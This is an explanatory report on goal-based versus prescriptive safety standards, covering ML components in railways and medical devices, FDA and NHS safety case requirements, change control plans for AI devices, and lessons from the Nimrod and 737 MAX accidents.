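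The developers trained a small network on 650 images from a train simulator game, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%. That is far too low for a safety function, but the safety argument contains no claim about the network. Its top claim is that the reported distance is always shorter than the actual clear distance. To support this, the developer must show that a path the checker accepts is a free track, that the geometrical formulas are correct, that the code implements them correctly and that the hardware runs the code reliably. Engineers can support the last three with established methods.

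The first of these claims needs more evidence. Henon argues that only a free track can look like two parallel lines at the right spacing. But a suitcase lying between the rails might hide neither of them, and the checker could then accept a blocked path. With this design, the difficult question is therefore whether a single claim about the world is true, rather than how the network behaves, and an assessor can at least challenge that claim directly.

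EN 50716 already covers this type of design. The "safety bag" in Table A.3 is an independent monitor that ensures the main computer's actions are safe, even if they are not correct, and the standard recommends it from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The standard also allows well-separated parts of a system to have different integrity levels. If the safety argument depended entirely on the checker, the network could perhaps be developed at Basic Integrity, where the standard does not advise against machine learning. The developer would then not have to argue against the "not recommended" rating.

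However, a checker can make a system more dangerous. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train that used a network to read signals in a small shunting yard. They added a checker that used conventional image processing to confirm each detection. They also tried a "safety shield", which used a map of the signals to ignore detections in the wrong place and to stop the train if the system detected no signal where the map showed one. They ran 500 simulations of each combination.

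| Shield | Checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect score in the first row is worthless because the network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there, so the train hardly moved. The checker rejected every false detection, which let the train proceed. But it also rejected many correct ones, and adding it to the shield raised the share of dangerous runs from 17.2% to 37%. In some of these runs, the network correctly read a signal as permission to proceed, and the signal then changed back to stop. The shield no longer applied by then, so the train could run past the signal if the checker rejected the new reading.

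After a rejection, Henon's checker reports a clear distance of zero, so the train stops. But when the checker in Gruteser et al. rejects a stop signal, the train loses the information that would have stopped it. A developer who relies on a checker therefore has to show that every rejection leaves the train in a safe state and that rejections are rare enough for the train to be useful.

Henon says the method works best for problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find. Detecting rails suits it because rails have a known shape and spacing. Railways still have no accepted technique for detecting things like smoke and people, which lack that regularity, and no simple checker to use instead.

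## What happened when health regulators asked for safety arguments?

Makers of medical devices, like railway applicants, usually need a regulator's permission before they put a new product into use. They also follow international standards, two of which matter most for software.

ISO 14971 covers risk management. The device maker lists the hazards and estimates how likely each one is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it has set in advance, since the standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It then reduces any risk that is too high, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by warning the user. Finally, it judges the remaining risk and keeps collecting information once the device is on sale.

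IEC 62304 covers the software process. The manufacturer assigns its software to class A, B or C according to the worst injury it could contribute to, and higher classes require more work. The standard requires activities such as planning, testing and problem tracking but, unlike IEC 61508, has no tables of recommended techniques.

A regulator then reviews the maker's file. In the United States, many moderate-risk devices go through 510(k), a procedure in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. This resembles the railway option of comparing a new system with a reference system. Higher-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. A new kind of device with no predicate can take the De Novo route.

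A file can therefore contain a list of hazards, test reports and a comparison with an older device, but no safety argument. Regulators in the United States and health authorities in England have both asked for safety arguments, with very different results.

### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump feeds fluids such as painkillers, insulin or liquid food into a patient at a controlled rate. A pump that runs too fast or too slowly, or stops without sounding an alarm, can badly hurt the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received many reports of software errors, flat batteries, broken parts, failed alarms and confusing controls. Makers sometimes recorded the cause as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these problems to the design.

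On 23 April 2010 the FDA wrote to pump makers about the problems and issued draft guidance that asked for a "safety assurance case" with each 510(k) submission. The FDA published the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The top claim of a case concerns the safety of the pump for its intended users and conditions. Below that, the maker has to argue that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards:

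- delivering the right drug at the wrong time, dose or volume, or to the wrong patient or part of the body
- delivering the wrong drug
- contamination
- physical injury, such as burns, electric shock or air in the bloodstream

For example, a pump that hangs much higher than the patient can cause an overdose, because gravity pulls the drug down the tube. The maker might claim that its pump prevents this and fit a valve that resists the extra pressure. The evidence could be flow measurements with the pump at several heights. In the argument, the maker would have to explain why those heights cover what happens on a ward or in an ambulance, and why the valve will still work after years of use.

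The FDA also recommends a separate argument, which it calls a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. Makers should justify the pass mark for each safety measure and be able to trace every hazardous situation to at least one measure they have tested in the final design. They can choose the format, but if they invent their own, they should add a summary to help reviewers navigate it.

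Like UL 4600, the guidance combines this open request with long lists of things to consider. Its tables of possible causes include a stuck key, a pet that damages the pump at home and a warning that appears so often that nurses ignore it. The FDA presents these as examples and expects the maker to look for more. Its reviewers also check the arguments against reports from pumps already in use, which helps them catch a case that reads well but leaves out a common failure.

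### What the pilot measured

The FDA tried the approach on 30 submissions that makers sent between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, makers took more days to answer the agency's questions, but the FDA cleared more pumps and makers withdrew fewer submissions. The agency's own review time did not change significantly.

These results describe the review process and do not measure harm to patients. A higher clearance rate is good if makers found and fixed hazards while writing their cases, but less welcome if tidy arguments just made reviewers easier to persuade. The longer replies could mean that reviewers asked better questions or that makers struggled with an unfamiliar format.

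The sample was also small, and the FDA does not give the clearance rates. If it had cleared 21 of the 30 pumps, or 70%, the underlying rate could plausibly have been from 52% to 83%, so only a large improvement could be distinguished from chance.

The FDA made other changes in those years besides asking for safety cases. It held a public workshop, urged makers to meet its staff early in development and offered to look at their software before they submitted it. From November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered makers. It reports that inspection findings improved and that firms took corrective action as a result of the inspections, which suggests that ordinary enforcement accounted for some of the improvement.

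The FDA's account gives no figures for injuries or recalls before and after the change. To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would need to compare injuries per infusion for pumps with and without safety cases, and linking any standard to accident rates is hard. The pilot does show that a regulator can ask for safety cases without halting its reviews.

### Two safety cases for each system in England

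The National Health Service (NHS) in England has asked a much larger group for safety cases since 2009. Its standard DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it, such as hospitals. The standards cover software ranging from patient records to tools that help a doctor choose a treatment, including products that are not medical devices.

Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee a risk assessment that results in a clinical safety case. A maker can reuse its case for every customer, but each organisation using the system needs its own, because some hazards depend on where the system is used. The maker of a prescribing system might address a screen that lets a doctor enter milligrams instead of micrograms. The hospital would have to address what nurses do when its network fails,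 or an older pharmacy system that drops the list of allergies.

Both standards prescribe the process and the documents but leave the design open. They include no test for the quality of a safety case, and there is no central monitoring of whether organisations have written one.

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Of these, 178 said how many digital systems they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments because each hospital needs its own safety case.

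| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's and user's | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Maker's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| User's only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The missing data could change the figures a great deal, but the overall result would still be poor. Even if every deployment missing from the last row had both safety cases, about 41% of all deployments would still have neither.

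Thirteen organisations reported both cases for every system they used, and the largest of them had 50. Sixteen reported none. The median organisation had both cases for 25.6% of its systems. The share across all deployments is lower because organisations with many systems tended to do worse.

These figures count documents, and a missing document does not prove that a system is dangerous. One organisation replied that suppliers should provide their safety cases by default but that it kept no record of them, so some of the missing cases may exist in suppliers' files. Some of the cases that do exist may be worthless. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess quality, but they describe cases that were barely altered templates or that hospitals had copied from one another. Organisations also differed in what they counted. One included only its "five core" record systems, while the longest list had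 1,115 entries. Two of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem because they run businesses that sell clinical safety services, though the numbers came from the NHS organisations.

A council of NHS clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for years. An error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. This example is a good answer to the claim that years without apparent trouble prove a system safe, but it does not show that a safety case would have caught the error.

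### Why the cases were missing

The same researchers went back to the replies to look for causes, and BMJ Group summarised their findings in August 2026. They identified four:

- Staff did not understand the standards.
- Organisations lacked basic governance, such as a central register of their systems.
- The procedures for checking systems did not work well.
- Managers treated the safety officer's role as an extra duty for someone with another job.

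NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The earlier survey found an average of 107 deployments per trust, or about 82 for each full-time officer. In a year of 220 working days, an officer would have less than three days for each system. The actual time may be even lower, because the written replies suggested that officers spent less time on the work than the figures implied. Oskrochi and colleagues add that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

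Artificial intelligence has exposed these weaknesses. Many hospitals and surgeries now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that a letter from NHS England about these tools revealed that many clinicians did not know they had legal duties.

Those duties are also weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they call compliance a legal requirement. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, published for a consultation in 2026, explains that organisations so far need only "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply and extended it to suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

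The English figures don't settle whether goal-based standards work, because nobody checked that the safety cases existed, which would have been as easy as checking compliance with a fixed rule. Hospitals might have ignored a prescriptive standard just as widely. The FDA, by contrast, had 20 makers to deal with, and its reviewers read each case before a pump went on sale. Still, a safety case does demand more skill than a fixed rule. With three days per system, an officer could fill in a template but could hardly write a sound argument or find the flaws in a supplier's.

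For the review, NHS England held 11 focus groups with makers, health and care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They asked for more selective prescription, with stricter requirements where the risk is high and more freedom elsewhere. Many favoured tiers like those for medical devices. They also wanted closer tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. Every group found gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI.

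A separate national commission on AI in healthcare proposed continuous monitoring of AI-enabled devices in use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

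### Approving a model's changes in advance

A safety case describes a device at one moment, but makers often want to retrain learned components on new data. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Many makers would rather leave a model unchanged than submit it again, even if its accuracy is falling.

Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a maker does not need to submit a new notification for a change that is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already cleared. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps the same parts.

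In the first part, the maker should list a small number of specific modifications and give a reason for each. The second is a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating it and releasing the update. The third is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will keep the risks under control.

One of the FDA's invented examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, and the plan allows this as long as the model still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original model detected 92% of emergencies and the plan permits a loss of at most two percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new model's detection rate must stay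 above 90%. If the new model detects 920 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, the lower end is about 90.2% and the update passes. If it detects 460 of 500, the rate is the same but the lower end drops to about 89.3%, so the maker cannot release the update without more data.

The comparison is with the original device, not the most recent version. Otherwise, a model allowed to lose two points at each update might be ten points worse after five.

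In another version of the example, the retrained model can predict an emergency before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this but needs a new submission, because the plan did not mention it. The FDA reasons the same way about a maker of ventilator software that carries out a planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The maker can't release the update under the plan, even if the update is excellent.

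A plan therefore begins as a response to a goal and becomes a rule once the FDA authorises it.

| Part of the plan | Before authorisation | After authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | The maker proposes changes and gives reasons | The maker may make only these changes without a new submission |
| Protocol | The maker chooses the data, tests and pass marks, and justifies them | The maker must follow them |
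| Impact assessment | The maker argues that the tests will keep the device safe and effective | The maker consults it when considering a change outside the plan |

The goal is for the device to remain safe and effective for its intended patients. The FDA does not prescribe a retraining technique or a minimum accuracy for all devices, but it does require that a change keep the device within its intended use and that the maker be able to test the change. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell and may seize it or go to court.

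This arrangement suits a field with few accepted techniques. The regulator only has to judge whether one maker's tests are good enough for one set of changes, without knowing the best way to retrain every kind of model. The maker has to choose the pass mark before it sees the results, so it cannot lower the mark to let a disappointing update pass.

The maker applies the tests itself, which is the weak point. It must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but it keeps this in its own records. The FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of each update again, even when the maker later submits a new version of the device. If the test data no longer resemble the patients, perhaps because a hospital has started to treat older people, a model could pass every test in the plan and still get worse in practice. The FDA recommends that makers explain how they will monitor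 performance after an update and whether they could go back to an earlier version, but a maker may argue that its device does not need these measures.

The FDA is also willing to consider plans in which the software retrains and updates itself, and it advises makers to limit how far such updates can go. The French rail authority's conditions would rule out such plans for now.

At least one maker has used a plan on a real product. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated model had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick people it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy people it classifies correctly). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in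 both the training and test sets.

The European Union is moving in the same direction. Its AI Act exempts changes the provider defined in advance from a new conformity assessment, and a proposed reform of its medical device law would introduce similar plans. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. If a vague description is enough, a maker could use it to cover almost any update. A strict reading would limit the plan to changes the maker could foresee, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of the most innovative devices often cannot foresee future changes.

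## How do safety arguments and checklists fail?

Disputes about safety standards often come down to different assumptions about who knows best, who can be trusted and whether the available techniques work.

| Question | Assumption behind fixed rules | Assumption behind goals |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows best how to make the product safe? | A committee that has seen many products | The developer, who knows this one |
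| Who can be trusted? | Some developers will cut corners, so an inspector must be able to check each step | Developers will argue honestly, or a competent assessor will notice when they don't |
| Do the techniques work? | Yes, so using them is enough | Not always, so the developer must show results for this product |

Machine learning most undermines the assumption that the techniques a standard requires will work. It also weakens the case for leaving everything to the developer, who may know the training data well but be unable to explain the model's answers. Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that using AI in open settings such as public roads creates uncertainty in the assurance process itself. Assessors have more trouble catching a bad safety argument when they have no accepted way to test it.

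Accidents provide some evidence about these assumptions. The loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 shows how a safety argument can fail, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a product can comply with its certification requirements and still be dangerous.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy fire was not involved. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

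According to the Review's executive summary, fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay next to a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod case, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

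The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares several claims in the finished case with the real aircraft.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
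| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or maintained a Nimrod could have corrected most of these errors. But the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The developers had listed the risk of a fire from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left it "open" and "unclassified", along with many others. In total, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% were unclassified. The Ministry's team later rated H73 as "tolerable", which the Review considers plainly wrong. The safety case also missed the most likely route for the fuel. A valve just forward of the bay could expel fuel during refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep into the bay through the joints. This had happened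 before, but nobody took it into account in the analysis.

There were several chances to catch the errors. The Review found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The Ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it deeply regretted the loss of life and had already learnt from the mistakes in its safety review.

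The Review also blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed because much of it came before the aircraft's design changed and its use became more demanding. The aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for about half of those years, and the RAF had flown the fleet harder since the late 1990s.

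### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself is partly at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) criticises safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, but they will look for different things if asked how it could kill somebody. In the Nimrod case, a person who already thought the aircraft safe had little reason to look for the fire suppression system.

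Bias can also spread to the regulator, who reads a long argument for safety and begins to think like the person who wrote it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related problem, a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments and little of it making the system safe.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he looked back on the Nimrod inquiry and called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that a platform was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, in which the top goal is usually that the system is safe. He had seen diagrams several yards long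 and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

Habli and colleagues reject some of Leveson's objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project. They accept that confirmation bias is a risk. The timing objection is false as a general rule, but it fits the Nimrod, whose safety case came more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service.

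Others doubt that the bias is unique to safety cases. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why people who certify US civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another writer knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. This testimony is useful because the writer knew the work, but an observer can easily miss a bias, and neither writer offered measurements.

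Another message in that thread pointed out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for their safety has many flaws, so finding a flaw does not prove that a system is dangerous. A regulator still has good reason to refuse approval, because it cannot tell which of the badly argued systems are safe.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If so, the practical question is how to limit the damage this bias does.

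Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and did not want to abolish them. He recommended that the military bring them in-house, shorten them, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". He also took up advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". Renaming them may not change much. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, later found that many safety cases were still collections of evidence with no coherent argument.

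Safety arguments can also turn into checklists. Kelly warned about "prescriptive safety cases", whose writers go through a standard clause by clause and lose sight of whether the result is convincing. He thought an organisation should worry when every safety case in its field starts to look the same. This happened at some English hospitals, which copied one another's safety cases.

### When the software met its requirements

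Ladkin's question about civil aviation became more pressing after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. A software function called MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. In both accidents, it did so repeatedly because a single sensor gave a false reading of this angle.

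Certification depends heavily on how the manufacturer classifies a possible failure. Under US guidance for airliners, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours and must not result from any single fault. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

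The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in September 2019. In simulator tests, Boeing had reproduced the unwanted movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms that the tests had left out.

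Indonesia's investigators reported the following month that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The reliance on one sensor had met all the certification requirements. Among other contributing factors, the investigators listed a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives placed more blame on Boeing's management and on weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

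These inquiries did not attribute the crashes to MCAS departing from its specification. (On most of the aircraft, a software error did disable a separate warning that the two sensors disagreed.) An assessor who follows DO-178C checks that software satisfies its requirements, so the assessor can do this work perfectly and still approve a dangerous function if somebody has misjudged how severe a failure would be or written the wrong requirement.

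The crashes are not simply evidence against prescription, because the guidance sets target failure rates and Boeing's hazard assessment contained a kind of safety argument, with a claim about pilots and tests to support it. Like the Nimrod case, Boeing's assessment relied on a belief about how people would use the aircraft, and Boeing did not test that belief under the conditions that mattered.

### Writing down the doubts

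Several remedies have the developer or a reviewer look for reasons why the argument could be wrong. A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument is called a defeater. The Nimrod case could have had at least three:

- **Against a claim.** The case held that the duct was in use only during engine start. A crew member could have objected that it was hot throughout the flight.
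- **Against the evidence.** The estimate of one leak in a million hours conflicted with the maintenance records.
- **Against the reasoning.** Thirty years of safe flying did not show that newer refuelling equipment was safe.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, part of writing the safety case. The developer records each defeater next to the part of the argument it calls into question and must answer it, for example with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. If a doubt remains, the developer must state it and explain why it is too small to affect the decision. The argument is good enough when no remaining doubt that anyone can identify would change that decision.

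For the stop-sign detector described earlier, one defeater is that haze added by software may not affect a camera as real fog does. The developer could answer it by photographing signs in real fog and comparing the model's scores, or make it irrelevant by preventing the car from driving itself in fog.

This takes time and lengthens a document that Haddon-Cave wanted to shorten. It is also hard to know when to stop. A developer could estimate how many serious defeaters remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's defeaters, so if the teams work independently, it has probably found about half of all of them. That suggests a total of about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. But if both teams have the same training and blind spots, their lists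 will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

The support for recording defeaters comes mainly from experience and worked examples. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which British practitioners and academics wrote by consensus, calls for critical review and a deliberate search for counter-evidence. This advice is sensible, but expert agreement is weaker evidence than a trial. The evidence is weaker still for methods that quantify the remaining doubt. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when practitioners used them. The methods' inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study.

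Writing doubts down also helps only if people who know the system take part. The crews and maintainers at Kinloss could have quickly supplied the first two Nimrod defeaters, while outside consultants with better software might have missed both.

### Checking the argument and the evidence separately

The robotaxi company Waymo distinguishes between the credibility of a safety argument and the credibility of its evidence (Favarò et al., 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). Checking the argument means asking whether the lower claims, if all true, would be enough to establish the top one. The evidence is checked separately, by asking whether each test or analysis is trustworthy and supports the claim attached to it.

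The two accidents show why this distinction is useful. A working fire suppression system in the Nimrod's bay would have been a fair reason to worry less about fire, but the bay did not have one. A reviewer who read only the argument would have found nothing wrong, because the reasoning was acceptable and only the supporting fact was false. Boeing did run its simulator tests, but pilots' success in them did not establish that crews would cope with a failed sensor and several alarms. A reviewer who checked only that the tests were genuine would have missed this.

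For a learned component, checking the evidence may mean repeating a test on new data, inspecting a sample of labels or looking for test images that also appear in the training set. Checking the argument requires someone who understands the whole vehicle and its surroundings. Few people can do both well, so a company probably needs two sets of reviewers and a way to settle their disagreements.

Waymo designed the checks and applies them to its own safety case, so outsiders can't easily tell how well they work. Even a very low crash rate would not show that the checks work, because the cars might have been just as safe without them. A record of the faults each check found, and of what Waymo changed as a result, would be better evidence.

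### Independent assessors

QinetiQ was supposed to independently check the Nimrod safety case. Its failure shows that hiring a separate company is not enough to ensure a proper check. The Review found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there.

Assessors may also check the wrong thing. According to Haddon-Cave, a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Kelly observed that organisations train people to write safety cases but overlook the skills needed to challenge them.

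An assessor therefore needs time to read the evidence, access to the product and its users, the skill to challenge what they find, and the power to refuse approval. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) helps assessors plan the work, but it is deliberately general and does not cover industry-specific requirements. Few people understand both machine learning models and safety engineering, so assessing machine learning this way is probably expensive.

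A customer or regulator can test its assessors by inserting a few known errors into a copy of a safety case, such as a protective system that does not exist, and counting how many they report. An assessor who finds two out of ten planted errors is unlikely to catch most of the real ones. A good score would be only modest reassurance, because finding planted errors in an argument is easier than judging a new technology.

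### Limits on acceptable arguments

A regulator can also restrict what a safety argument may rely on without prescribing the design. For example, SW01 limits what testing alone can show.

In its guide for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says a safety case should identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness, and explain how the operator is dealing with any important problems that remain. The case should also disclose where the operator has used AI to draft the text, build the arguments or carry out the analysis. Operators can hire others to do the work, but they must be able to understand the case and act on it, and the people who will use it must help prepare it.

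The guide lists symptoms of a poor safety case so that inspectors know which arguments to distrust. These include appeals to expert judgement that nobody has properly challenged, heavy reliance on probabilities to make up for weak engineering, and arguments, added after the operator has made its decisions, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The Nimrod Review influenced the guide, which reproduces the review's list of shortcomings. The regulator does not report whether safety cases have improved as a result.

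For learned components, a regulator could set limits that guard against known mistakes. It could reject a claim that two sensors fail independently unless the developer has measured how often they fail together. It could also reject a claim that a human will take over unless the developer has tested people with the alarms and distractions that a real failure would cause. Neither limit requires a particular sensor or training method, and an inspector could check compliance with both fairly easily.

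The regulator also has to prevent developers from choosing a convenient measure of success. In *Goal-based regulation*, the consultancy NCC Group warns that financial interests may lead companies to define "safe enough" to suit their business model. For example, a shipping company might report its average incident rate and ignore near misses in crowded waters. The regulator could require separate results for the most dangerous conditions, which would make poor performance in those conditions harder to hide in an average.

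However, each limit is a small prescriptive rule and may exclude a sound argument that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote it. The regulator can reduce this risk by letting developers depart from a limit if they explain why the usual objection does not apply, but someone at the regulator must then be able to judge the explanation.

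## Does either kind of standard reduce accidents?

Engineers know little about whether safety standards work, even in fields that have relied on them for decades. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, which grew out of a 2014 workshop on how to test whether standards work, Graydon and Holloway of NASA found "little compelling evidence" that standards for safety-critical software are effective overall. They compare relying on an untested standard to running an experiment in which developers build the software first and learn later whether it is safe. Unless somebody collects the right data along the way, the experiment is unplanned and unlikely to show whether the standard works.

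### What it would mean for a standard to work

Few standards define success in a testable way. ISO 26262, for example, offers guidance to "help avoid" risk but does not specify how much. Graydon and Holloway describe four things people might mean when they say a standard works.

In the most ambitious sense, a standard works if following it limits the uncertainty in a claim about the software. Each requirement would catch some faults that the others miss, so a certifier could judge whether dangerous ones are likely to remain. This sense matters most to someone deciding whether to approve a system, but Graydon and Holloway thought too little was known to say whether any standard meets it.

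A more modest meaning is that the standard makes developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them. A committee can compile a list of these mistakes from past accidents, but the list may not suit new technology. For instance, a ban on most backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly language programs, but it does not apply to most modern languages.

A standard might also work by making developers more competent. Engineers pick up good practice while working out how to comply, and the effort may keep out firms that lack the skill. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without standards. Finally, a standard may give certifiers leverage, because an assessor who can refuse a certificate can press a company to choose a safer design, even if the standard is vague.

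These meanings favour different kinds of standard. Prescriptive standards are well suited to preventing known mistakes. Goal-based standards depend heavily on somebody having the leverage to reject a weak argument. A study that measured only one of these things could make either kind look better than it is.

### Why aviation's record does not settle the question

Airliner software has an excellent safety record, and its developers follow DO-178C. This does not show that the standard reduces accidents, because careful developers may be the cause of both the compliance and the safety.

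Suppose a standard has no effect on accidents, but careful companies are more likely to follow it. Of 100 companies, half are careful and have one accident per million hours, while the careless half have five. Forty of the careful companies follow the standard, but only ten of the careless ones do. If all the companies operate for the same number of hours, those that follow the standard average 1.8 accidents per million hours and the others average 4.2, so the standard appears to cut the accident rate by more than half.

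Severe failures are also too rare to use for comparing standards. If software built to one standard failed catastrophically once in a billion hours, and software built to another failed twice as often, there would be a 74% chance that neither failed in its first 100 million hours. Graydon and Holloway add that standards change over the years and that some assessors are more lenient than others. A standard that suited older aircraft may also work less well for systems with more complex software or more autonomy.

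### Paperwork, designs and injuries in the North Sea

A safety rule can produce more paperwork, change how companies design and run their equipment, or reduce injuries. People often treat evidence of one effect as evidence of the others. The Nimrod had a safety case, but nobody fixed the hot-air duct. Neither the infusion pump pilot nor the English health survey measured injuries.

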